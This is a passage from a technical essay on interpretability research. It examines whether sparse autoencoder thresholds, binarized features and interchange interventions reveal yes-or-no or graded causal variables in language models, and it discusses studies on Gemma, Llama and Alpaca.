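The threshold depends on the penalty for an active feature and on how much error the feature removes from the reconstruction. These calculations don't take into account what the network does next. The network's response to the feature might be flat or steep at the threshold, or its only step might be at a different activation value.

Suppose an SAE has a threshold of θ = 0.2 and the model's answer depends only on how much of the France direction is in the activation. For simplicity, assume the score measures that amount exactly.

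| The answer switches at | Is the feature strength enough for the answer? | Is the on/off gate enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No: 0.05 and 0.15 both become 0 but lead to different answers | No |
| 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No: 1 and 6 are both "on" but lead to different answers |

A threshold that is too low does little harm, because a researcher can still apply a second cutoff of 4 to the strengths. If the threshold is too high, the SAE sets amounts with different effects to zero, and no variable built from its strengths can distinguish them. The researcher would have to go back to the scores from before the threshold was applied, or train another SAE with a lower sparsity penalty.

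Amounts below θ stay in the network, because an SAE normally runs alongside it as a measuring device and the later layers receive the original activation. If that activation contains 0.15 of the France direction, the SAE outputs a strength of 0, but the later layers still receive the 0.15. If an SAE drops twenty features with a strength of 0.15 each, and their directions are at right angles to each other, the squared error is 20 × 0.0225 = 0.45, nearly half the average squared length of an activation.

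The threshold does become a causal boundary in one kind of experiment. To find out how much an SAE leaves out, Rajamanoharan and colleagues feed its reconstruction to the later layers in place of the original activation and measure how much worse the model predicts text. In this altered network, a France score of 0.19 has no effect through the France feature, and a score of 0.21 has its full effect. Inserting the SAE creates this jump, so it is not evidence of a jump in the original network.

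Negative scores raise a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues describe a single direction on which "man" scores positive and "woman" scores negative. ReLU and JumpReLU both set negative scores to zero, so "woman" gets the same value as a word unrelated to gender. An SAE can make up for this with a second feature that points the other way. Zhu and colleagues prefer to keep the k scores furthest from zero. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to JumpReLU, with learned thresholds on both sides of zero. The resulting variable has a strong positive range, a strong negative range and a single "off" value for everything between.

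Transcoders come closer to a causal threshold, because they predict what an MLP block does with its input. A transcoder feature offsets its sparsity penalty by improving the prediction of the block's output, which is an effect inside the network. But a feature may clear its threshold without making a difference to the model's final answer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of several language models and trained a linear correction for the result. The sparsified MLPs reproduced the blocks' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, yet kept the models' predictions closer to the originals. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

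Their study also found transcoder features that closely match single neurons. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical such feature is active about a third as often as its neuron. On the other inputs that activate the neuron, the feature is zero, but the neuron still contributes to the block's output.

One could also train an SAE on behaviour directly. McDougall and colleagues fine-tune a few of their SAEs with a loss that includes the change in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation. This ties the features more closely to the output, but it doesn't turn thresholds into steps in the response. Even if the loss contained only that change and a penalty of λ per active feature, a feature would stay on whenever removing it increased the change by more than λ. If the response rose smoothly from zero, there would still be a cut-off at the activation strength where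 this increase reaches λ, and that threshold would be a tolerance of the kind discussed earlier.

### When scores form two clusters

The best reason to treat a threshold as a real boundary is that it may fall between two groups of scores. In the toy example at the start of this section, scores near 0 come from interference and scores near 2 come from the feature itself. A threshold between them separates inputs that have the feature from inputs that lack it, and that distinction would exist even if no one had trained an SAE.

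The training rule supports this defence. Suppose that, when the feature is absent, its whole score is interference that other features already account for. Keeping the feature then adds an error of z². When the feature is present, suppose that the score is exact, so keeping it saves z². Among inputs with a score of θ, the average saving is

(share with the feature − share without it) · θ²

and the threshold settles where this equals λ. With the toy example's distributions, θ is about 1.18 for λ = 0.04 and about 1.20 for λ = 0.08. Doubling the price barely moves the threshold, whereas in the case of a single isolated feature it moved from 0.20 to 0.28. The clusters fix the threshold here, much as well-separated clusters of effects gave the same variable under many different tolerances.

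It is unclear how many real features look like this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that they haven't tested the toy example and that it "could be totally off". They guess that most features are "essentially binary", such as whether a text is about basketball, and that the strength tracks the model's confidence. They add that the exact strengths must matter for reconstruction, since otherwise SAEs could round them.

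Researchers could check for clusters in a given feature in two ways:

- Plot the scores before the activation function, because the strengths no longer show anything below θ. A dip in the plot near θ suggests two groups. A smooth decline through θ suggests that the price chose the cut-off.
- Train several SAEs with different values of λ, find the same feature in each, and compare the thresholds. If they stay put on a common scale, the scores probably have a gap there. If they grow roughly with √λ, the threshold mostly reflects the price.

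Passing both checks would show that the threshold marks a real division among the inputs. The network might still respond gradually to strength within the upper group, for example by becoming more likely to answer "Paris" as the strength rises from 1.5 to 2.5. To rule that out, an experimenter has to set the strength to several values on each side of the threshold and measure the output.

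## What is gained and lost when feature strengths are reduced to on and off?

An SAE with a threshold still gives a number for every active feature. Several research groups have tried discarding that number and keeping only whether the feature is on, which is called binarization. Binarization removes nothing that matters to the output if the network responds the same way to every strength above zero. Otherwise, the binarized features should be a worse substitute for the original activations.

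### Weak activations are harder to label

People usually binarize feature strengths because they find strong activations much easier to interpret than weak ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and found a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its strength is above 5. A strength above 5 is therefore much better evidence of Arabic text than the mere fact that the feature is on.

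One of the researchers also rated many features at evenly spaced levels of strength, without knowing which were SAE features and which were single neurons. Stronger activations fitted the proposed labels better, possibly because the SAE learned a direction slightly off the right one, so unrelated text gets small positive scores.

Weak activations, however, carry some information. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature whose strong activations fall on apostrophes and whose weak ones often fall on other punctuation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a second model graded how well about a thousand activations per feature matched the feature's label. Weaker activations got lower grades but often still marked related ideas.

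Tests that use only a feature's strongest examples do not show what its weaker activations mean. *From What to How* (2025) reports that in CLIP, a model that links images with text, the features with the strongest top activations were also the clearest. But it measured clarity on each feature's 20 most activating images, so the result does not cover weaker activations.

Treating every strength above zero as "on" can also hide a distinction that is easy to label. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, which studies single neurons rather than SAE features, finds that different concepts activate the same neuron in different ranges, with little overlap. An on/off reading of such a neuron would not distinguish between those concepts.

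These findings concern which texts produce which strengths, whereas proportionality concerns what the strengths do. Bricken and colleagues' model has only one layer, so doubling a feature's strength roughly doubles its effect on the *logits* (the scores that the model turns into word probabilities). When the researchers set the Arabic feature to zero, predictions changed more where it had been stronger. Strengths of 1 and 6 both count as "on", but they affect the next word's probabilities differently. On/off is therefore not enough to account for those probabilities in this model, whether or not it is enough for the labels.

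### Binary sparse coders

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) aimed to eliminate weak activations. They also worried that an SAE might encode information in exact feature strengths that labels don't capture. For example, a France feature might have a strength of about 2 in texts on sport and about 3 in texts on food. Later layers could use this difference, but the label "France" would not capture it.

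Their remedy adds one step to a TopK SAE:

*â* = decoder(Binarise(TopK(scores))) + constant vector

Binarise turns every positive number into 1, so an active feature always adds the same vector to the reconstruction. The toy France feature from earlier added (0.24, 0.32) at strength 0.4 and (3.6, 4.8) at strength 6. The best single vector for both cases is (1.92, 2.56), which is 2.8 too long for the weak case and 2.8 too short for the strong one.

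Quirke and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind but focused on *skip-transcoders*, transcoders with an extra linear path from the block's input to its output. They used two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B.

To score a feature, they had the language model Llama 3.1 read 40 passages that activate it and write a label. Llama then used the label to judge 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. In the *detection* test it had to say whether a passage activated the feature, and in the *fuzzing* test whether a highlighted token did. The result is an F1 score, which is 1 for perfect judgments and falls with both false alarms and misses. For the larger model, with 32 features active per token, the averages over four layers were:

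| Test | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, all features count equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, all features count equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by how often each feature fires | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by how often each feature fires | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Binary features do better in every row, but these figures come from a single training run of each coder. Three runs of each coder for the smaller model gave mixed results. Binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing when all features counted equally, but often did worse when the scores were weighted by frequency.

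The weighting matters so much because a few features fire very often. In one layer of the smaller model, the most frequent binary feature was on for over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was on for more than 10%. The very frequent features also tended to be hard to interpret. If nine features score 0.9 and fire on 0.1% of tokens each, and a tenth scores 0.4 and fires on 50%, the plain average is 0.85, but the weighted average is 0.41 because nearly all the firing comes from the tenth feature.

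Quirke and colleagues suspect that training pushed the information usually found in weak activations into these frequent features. If they are right, binarization moved *polysemanticity*, the tendency of one unit to respond to unrelated things, instead of removing it. They suggest that polysemanticity may be impossible to remove completely, though they say they cannot prove it.

Binarization also reduced accuracy. The language model's predictions got worse when either kind of coder's output replaced the original, but the binary kind made them worse by more.

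The results on *sparse probing* are harder to read. This test asks how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept from a small number of features. The paper's text reports that binary coders did worse than continuous ones before fine-tuning and better afterwards. Its own scores for the smaller model don't quite match that description:

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
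|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Fine-tuning hardly affected the comparison. Binary coders were ahead at three of the four layers and behind at layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning.

Quirke and colleagues conclude that they "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes." The interpretability part of that conclusion rests mainly on the smaller model, since binary features remained more interpretable in the larger one even after weighting. More runs of the larger model could change this part. Quirke and colleagues also propose a dictionary with both binary and continuous features, because some concepts suit discrete values and others continuous ones, and they would prefer to let the data determine the mixture. Proportionality gives a reason to favor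 this proposal, since it does not imply that every feature in a network should have the same kind of variable.

### Good labels and good predictions are not causal fit

A feature that is easy to label may still be the wrong variable for explaining what the network does. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score into groups that fired about equally often. They set one group at a time to zero and measured how much worse the language model predicted text. The effect was about the same for almost every group, and only two groups with very high scores had a clearly larger one. Over most of the range, a feature's score did not predict its importance to the model.

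Even a perfect score can overstate how well a label fits. One binary feature, which Llama labelled as the verb "search" and its variants, scored perfectly on both tests, although it stayed off at several occurrences of those words. The tests did not reveal this because the non-activating passages were chosen at random, and few random passages contain the word "search".

Binarized features can also work very well for classifying texts. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) took ready-made JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and added up each feature's strengths over all the tokens in a text. They set every total above 1 to 1 and every other total to 0, then trained a simple classifier on these values to recognise, for example, toxic comments and attempts to get round a model's safety rules. This classifier beat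 those that used word counts or the model's raw activations. Keeping the strengths of only the 20 or 50 strongest features per token, without binarizing, was sometimes slightly better.

Discarding the strengths therefore barely reduced the performance of this kind of classifier. This is weak evidence about the network itself. First, the binarized variable depends on a feature's total strength across tokens, which is not quite the same as whether the feature was on. A feature with a strength of 0.3 on each of four tokens gets a 1, while one with a strength of 0.9 on a single token gets a 0. Second, the "effect" is the output of a separate classifier that was trained on zeros and ones.

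In another experiment, Gallifant and colleagues used features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict whether a 9-billion-parameter version would answer questions correctly. These predictions were nearly as good as predictions from the larger model's own features, and sometimes better. This shows that features can predict a model's performance well without causing it, because the smaller model played no part in producing the larger one's answers.

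Some researchers binarize feature strengths out of caution. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE features to test hypotheses about collections of text, keeps only on/off values by default on the grounds that the meaning of the strengths is poorly understood. It still reports that the strengths are useful for writing labels. Discarding the strengths is sensible when researchers can't interpret them, but the network may well use them anyway.

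### Two dictionaries or one variable at two grains

The rise in loss that Quirke and colleagues measured is better evidence, because it concerns the network's own output. If later layers depended only on which features were on, discarding the strengths would not have raised the loss, so the rise suggests that the network uses them.

But Quirke and colleagues trained new binary coders instead of binarizing the features of an existing coder, and the new features may have different directions and fire on different texts. A new binary feature is therefore not simply a coarser version of a continuous one in Fang and Zhang's sense, because a strength of 6.02 in one dictionary doesn't guarantee anything about a feature in another. The experiment compares two different sets of variables, and part of the extra loss may come from the difficulty of training binary coders. Binary SAEs failed almost completely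 with the usual optimiser, and Quirke and colleagues had to switch to another. Because the features are new, the gain in interpretability also doesn't show that binarizing an existing feature would make it easier to label.

An autoencoder trained with on/off features may learn different features from one trained with graded strengths. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that turns a feature on whenever its score is zero or more. Instead of a TopK rule, it uses a training penalty on the entropy of the on/off values across a batch of inputs, which discourages features from firing often or together. At four of the five layers they tested in Llama 3.2 models, it found more interpretable features than any of the ordinary SAEs and transcoders they compared it with. They think that binarization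 splits continuous attributes, such as the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, into several binary features.

It is easy to see how a split could work. Three binary features could share one direction and switch on at strengths of 1, 2 and 3:

| Strength | "Above 1" | "Above 2" | "Above 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The features are each binary, but together they form an ordinal variable with four levels. Like "above 4" and "above 7" in the earlier example, they are not separate causes. So a network can have many good binary features even if its underlying variables are graded.

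Splitting also takes up room in the dictionary. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the best size for a binary coder might be too large to train at a reasonable cost.

### A few levels instead of two

Cho and colleagues also tried letting each feature have more than two levels. In their "more-bit decoding", the autoencoder combines several binary values into one number before rebuilding the activation. Two bits give the levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, three bits give eight levels, and four bits give sixteen. The number of directions in the decoder stays the same. At layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B they found:

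| Levels per feature | Reconstruction error | Interpretable features | Average interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0110 | 3,882 | 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 2,951 | 0.371 |
| 8 | 0.0070 | 2,170 | 0.391 |
| 16 | 0.0066 | 2,029 | 0.376 |

Going from two levels to four gives three quarters of the total reduction in error. The average score rises slightly with the extra levels, but the number of interpretable features falls by almost half, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the merging of features that binarization had split. For these activations, two values look too coarse and sixteen are barely better than eight, which favours an ordinal variable with a handful of levels. The evidence is only suggestive, because each row is a separately trained autoencoder and the error measures how well it rebuilds the activation, where a small error can still have a large effect on the output.

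Cho and colleagues argue that even their two-level version loses no more information than the alternatives. Their figures support this at layer 11, where the binary autoencoder and the ReLU SAE both have errors of about 0.01. At layer 14, however, the binary autoencoder's error is 0.04 and the ReLU SAE's is 0.00003. The ReLU SAE may have achieved its lower error by using many more features on each input, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much information is lost through binarization.

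A fairer comparison keeps the dictionary and rounds the strengths. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) do this in *Interpretability as Compression* as one step in choosing between SAEs. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations, and look for the SAE that needs the fewest bits while keeping the error within a chosen tolerance. To count the bits fairly, they store the strengths less and less precisely until the error becomes too large.

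Quirke and colleagues describe this work as 8-bit quantization, meaning rounding to 256 levels, but the eight bits are only an assumption in an example. The example is an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token. Saying which feature is active takes about 14.6 bits. Its strength takes 7, because the eighth would record a sign that is always positive. The total is

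65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token.

Feature strengths take up about a third of the message, so binarizing this SAE would shorten the message by a third at most. Most of the bits specify which features are on.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on pictures of handwritten digits and found that about 5 bits per active feature, or roughly 32 levels, were enough. The rounding changed the squared error by about 0.0001, against a tolerance of 0.0150, so these SAEs did not need exact feature strengths. The experiment measured only the quality of the rebuilt pictures, so it doesn't establish how few levels a language model would tolerate. Their method can also apply the tolerance to a language model's predictions, which would measure the kind of loss that matters for a causal variable.

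### Networks retrained to use on/off codes

In an earlier project, *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned language models so that certain activations could only be sums of a few vectors, called *codes*, from a fixed list, called a *codebook*. At each of these points, the network finds the *k* codes closest in direction to the activation, adds them up and passes on the sum. A code is either in the sum or not, so it has no strength. They did this partly because earlier work had raised the concern that weakly active neurons can "smuggle" information between layers.

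The networks coped surprisingly well. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, lower loss means better prediction:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 |
| 410M, 64 codes at a time in each attention head | 2.55 |
| 410M, 8 codes at a time in each attention head | 2.74 |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 |

Restricting each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to eight codes at a time reduced performance about as much as replacing the model with one less than half its size. Allowing more codes recovered much of the lost performance, as one would expect if combinations of codes can partly replace feature strengths.

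Tamkin and colleagues also showed that codes causally affect a network's predictions. They trained a small network on sequences of numbers from a machine with 100 states and found codes that stood for particular states. When they replaced the codes for one state with the codes for another, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the other state. This is an interchange intervention on a truly binary variable, because the fine-tuned network can't produce intermediate strengths to test.

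The binary description fits because the researchers built the network to use on/off codes, much as inserting a JumpReLU SAE creates a jump. This shows that a network can learn to work with such codes, but not that ordinary networks already do. Tamkin and colleagues first trained the codes without changing the network's own weights, and the results were much worse, so the unmodified network evidently relied on something the codes left out. That may have included feature strengths, though with so few codes it could also have been features the codebook didn't cover.

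To separate these possibilities, a test must change only the feature strengths and keep the network and dictionary fixed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a suitable intervention, which it calls *support-preserving resampling* and uses to rank features by importance. Wherever a feature fires, the experimenter replaces its strength with another nonzero strength drawn from those it takes elsewhere, and leaves the feature off everywhere else. The swap does not change the on/off description, so if that description were enough to determine the model's output, the output would not change either. Any change in the output must come from differences in strength that binarization discards.

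## How can an experiment tell a yes-or-no variable from a graded one?

The instruction "switch the France feature on" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a strength. One experimenter could follow it by setting the feature to 3 and another by setting it to 8, and they may get different answers from the model.

Changing someone's total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way, because the same total can consist of different mixtures of LDL and HDL. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong takes this example from a 2004 article by Spirtes and Scheines and points out that the ambiguity would remain even in a perfectly randomised trial.

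Dong calls an intervention *well-defined* if the effect of interest is determinate, at least roughly, and the experimenter can identify that effect from the intervention. Whether this holds depends on the effect, so changing total cholesterol may be ambiguous for heart disease but not for some other outcome. On the logistic curve used earlier, switching a feature "on" is ill-defined if "on" means any strength above zero. This is true even if the effect of interest is only the model's more likely answer, because a strength of 3 gives "no" and a strength of 5 gives "yes".

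### Choosing the strength

Experimenters can remove the ambiguity in several ways:

- *Ablation to zero* turns the feature off. For an SAE feature this is a natural value, because the feature is off on most inputs anyway.
- *Clamping to a maximum* holds the feature at the highest strength found in some collection of texts, or at a multiple of it.
- *Swapping in a natural value* gives the feature the strength it had on another input.

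Ablation and clamping show whether the feature matters, but like the earlier comparison of strengths 0 and 6, they don't distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise. The result of clamping also depends on which texts supplied the maximum, and the response may already have levelled off at that strength.

A natural value can lie anywhere in the range that the network uses. Swapping one in is an interchange intervention, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that this restricts the experimenter to values that some real input produces. The value can still be odd in combination with the input it is swapped into. For example, a France strength of 8 is normal in a question about Paris, but it may never have occurred when the network processed a recipe for rice.

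### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers also use interchange interventions to test whole hypotheses about how a network solves a task. They write the hypothesis as a small causal model, with a few named variables between input and output, and guess which part of the network's activation corresponds to each variable. The test then goes as follows:

1. Pick a *base* input and a *source* input.
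2. In the causal model, run the base input, but give one variable the value it has on the source input. Note the answer.
3. In the network, run the base input, but replace the corresponding part of the activation with its value on the source input. Note the answer.
4. Check whether the two answers agree.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. If it does so after 860 out of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 0.86.

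Guessing which part of the network corresponds to a variable is usually the hard step, because the variable may be spread over thousands of neurons. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns that part by training. It rotates the activation vector into an equally long list of coordinates, each a weighted sum of the original neurons' activations. It then swaps some of these coordinates for their values on another input, and training adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers after the swap match the causal model's as often as possible.

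### How Alpaca compares prices

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. The prompt gave Alpaca a lower bound, an upper bound and a price, all between $0.00 and $9.99, and told it to say yes only if the price lay between the bounds. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

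Wu and colleagues wrote down four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly. For each one they searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt:

| Causal model | What the experimenter swaps | Kind of variable | Best IIA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | Yes or no | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
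| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether the price is below the upper bound | Two yes-or-no variables | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the bounds | Real number | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | Both bounds together | Pair of real numbers | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The baselines come from swapping with a random rotation instead of a learned one. They are well above zero because the causal model often predicts that the answer will stay the same, and a swap that does nothing gets all of those cases right. Alpaca's own accuracy more or less caps the score, so 0.85 is a reasonable ceiling. The yes-or-no models cover the whole distance from baseline to ceiling. The mid-point model covers about 40% of it and the bracket model about 48%, so both do clearly worse than the yes-or-no models but better than a random rotation.

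The scores also varied by layer and token. At layer 10, on a token shortly after the price, the left-and-right model scored 0.83, against 0.53 for a random rotation. In later layers the high scores moved to the last token of the prompt, from which Alpaca produces its answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca works out the comparisons around layer 10 and later copies the results to the last token.

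The alignment generalized well to new settings. A rotation trained on the bounds 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.95 on the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. The score was still 0.83 when the prompt included irrelevant sentences or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. The best score was 0.69, hardly better than the 0.66 for always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0 in the new settings.

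### What a swap can separate

A pair of prompts with small numbers illustrates how the hypotheses' predictions differ. In the base prompt, the bounds are 2 and 6 and the price is 3. In the source prompt, the bounds are 5 and 9 and the price is 7. The correct answer to both is "yes".

| Swapped into the base run | What the base run then works with | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The two yes-or-no variables | Above the lower bound, below the upper bound | yes |
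| The price | Price 7, bounds 2 and 6 | no |
| The mid-point | Mid-point 7, price 3, allowed distance 2 | no |
| The bracket | Price 3, bounds 5 and 9 | no |
| The two margins | 2 above the lower bound, 2 below the upper bound | yes |

If the network outputs "no" after the swap, the swapped coordinates did not hold just the two yes-or-no variables. If it outputs "yes", they did not hold the price. But the base run also outputs "yes" without a swap, so swapping coordinates that have no effect would produce "yes" too.

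Wu and colleagues give an example that avoids this weakness. The base input has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source input has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. Both answers are "no". The source price is above its lower bound and the base price is below its upper bound, so replacing only the base's value for "above the lower bound" with the source's should change the base answer to "yes". A network that keeps the base answer or copies the source answer will therefore be wrong.

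Neither pair can distinguish the yes-or-no variables from the *margins*, the amounts by which the price is inside each bound. In the small-number pair, the base margins are 1 and 3 and the source margins are 2 and 2. All four are positive, so the answer stays "yes" after a swap. In general, each yes-or-no variable is the sign of its margin, so swapping either one gives the same predicted answer. A causal model with graded margins would therefore get the same IIA as the model with two yes-or-no variables.

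Wu and colleagues did not include margins among their four candidates, and they acknowledge that the method can only compare causal models that someone has thought of. Their graded candidates, the mid-point and the bracket, describe the bounds and leave out the price, so they differ from the yes-or-no candidates in content as well as in being graded. The low scores for the graded candidates are therefore evidence about which information Alpaca uses at those tokens, but little evidence about whether it stores that information in graded form. Even the evidence about content is incomplete, because the bounds come before the price in the prompt and Alpaca could have stored a mid-point at earlier tokens that the search didn't cover.

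The swapped part is also large enough to hold a graded variable. In the successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the activation, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 coordinates, though a yes-or-no variable needs only one.

### A yes-or-no answer hides differences in degree

IIA compares answers, and a network's answer is usually its most likely token. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) observe in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this puts a threshold on a graded quantity, the log-odds of one answer over the other. Suppose a swap lowers a feature from 8 to 5 on the logistic curve. The log-odds of "yes" fall from 4 to 1 and its probability from 0.98 to 0.73, but the answer is still "yes", so IIA counts the swap as a full success for the on/off hypothesis. Using IIA therefore makes the effect binary before anyone chooses a cause, and as shown earlier, a coarser effect allows a coarser proportional variable.

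Training causes a second problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions learned by DAS often change the output more than copying the whole activation does, even though each direction is only part of that activation. On a film-review task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. This can happen because the effects of perpendicular parts roughly add up, so a whole activation with an effect of +4 can consist of one part with an effect of +12 and a remainder with an effect of −8. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, rewards the network for growing more confident in the target answer, so it favours parts like the +12. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the natural effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

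An exaggerated effect can make a graded variable look binary. Let the log-odds of "yes" start at −2, and let a natural swap raise them by 4. Compare this with a learned direction that has three times the effect, and suppose that half the change in strength gives half the change in log-odds:

| | P(yes) after half the change | P(yes) after the full change |
|---|---|---|
| Natural effect | 0.50 | 0.88 |
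| Tripled effect | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Half strength and full strength are easy to tell apart when the effect is its natural size, but both look equally "on" when it is tripled. Wu and colleagues also trained with cross-entropy, so anyone who reuses a rotation trained this way to look for a graded variable should first compare the size of its effect with that of copying the whole activation.

### When the alignment map draws the line

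A threshold can also enter through the *alignment map*, the rule that translates activations into the variables of the causal model. Geiger and colleagues give an example of a small network that compares two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with a pair of hidden units. One unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the other ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The causal model has a yes-or-no variable for "same", and the map sets it to yes if the two units are equal. Their inputs are 0s and 1s, but graded inputs show more clearly what the map does:

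| x₁ and x₂ | Hidden units | Value after the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | same |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0 | different |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0 | different |

The hidden units encode how far apart the inputs are. The map reduces that distance to a yes or a no, but the network may never do so.

A rotation alone can't cut a range at 4, because it only mixes numbers in fixed proportions. But DAS doesn't check whether the swapped coordinates take only two values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that DAS mostly ignores how coordinates translate into a variable's values and relies on the final output. Plotting the coordinates would be a simple first check. Two tight clusters would support a yes-or-no variable, while a continuous spread ordered by price minus lower bound would suggest a graded margin.

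Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map may be any reversible function, including highly non-linear ones, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm fits every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at each layer, every possible output can be produced by some activation. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations, compute any variable from it, and return an activation that produces the desired answer. A binary algorithm and a graded one would both score perfectly, so IIA couldn't be used to distinguish them.

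Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. With a non-linear map, a simple algorithm for the task reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. With linear maps, the IIA came close to 100% only after the model had been trained to do the task. The non-linear maps also failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training.

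Sutter and colleagues tested a small network that received four vectors of real numbers and had to detect whether the first pair and the last pair both matched or both differed. Algorithms with yes-or-no variables for "these two are equal" aligned almost perfectly under the non-linear map. An algorithm that instead stored the first vector reached only about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think their map was too small to find it, since the hidden activations do seem to contain the vector. A graded variable can therefore score lower than a binary one just because it is harder to find.

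Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and are willing to say, in a minimal sense, that the network implements all of those algorithms, but they deny that every such claim explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that. This standard favours Wu and colleagues' alignment, which transferred to new bounds and new wording. But it doesn't distinguish yes-or-no variables from margins, since both predict the same answers even for new bounds.

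A fair test also needs inputs on which the feature is active to different degrees. If its strength is either 0 or about 6 on every test input, the test can't distinguish an effect of the feature being on from an effect of its strength being about 6. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a similar problem in a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. A causal model that identifies the wrong input as the cause passes the formal test for abstraction, and the mistake shows up only when the inputs differ.

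Averages can also hide differences between inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) examined how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves items from a list of ten short statements, such as who filled a cup with beer. Gemma was right more than 98% of the time, but only 24% of pairs of inputs were interchangeable under the causal model being tested, which tracks positions in the list. The method then separates the inputs that the causal model describes well from those it doesn't. An on/off description of a feature could likewise fit some inputs well and others poorly.

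### The price task on a newer model

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) returned to the price task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gets 96% of the prompts right. They adopted the causal model with two yes-or-no variables and used it to predict when the language model would make mistakes. They didn't test it against alternatives, so their study doesn't repeat Wu and colleagues' comparison.

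One of their methods swaps the variables from a new prompt into old prompts that the model had answered correctly, and checks whether the answers match the causal model's predictions. When the currency symbol was changed, this check separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's own confidence scored 0.63 at best. The located variables evidently matter to the model's answers.

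Another method provides tentative evidence that these variables have degrees. Researchers assume that each variable has a fixed set of separate values, train a classifier to tell the values apart, and use the classifier's certainty to predict whether the model is right. This method scored 0.78 after the change of currency and 0.87 after the researchers added typing errors. If activations always matched "above" or "below" exactly, the classifier would be equally certain every time, so its certainty could not predict whether the model was right. But this is only a correlation, and the variation in activations might be noise that accompanies difficult prompts without affecting the answer.

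### Swapping strengths between active inputs

The decisive test is a version of support-preserving resampling, described earlier: swap strengths between two inputs on which the feature is active, and see whether the output changes. Instead of drawing strengths at random, an experimenter can choose the pairs:

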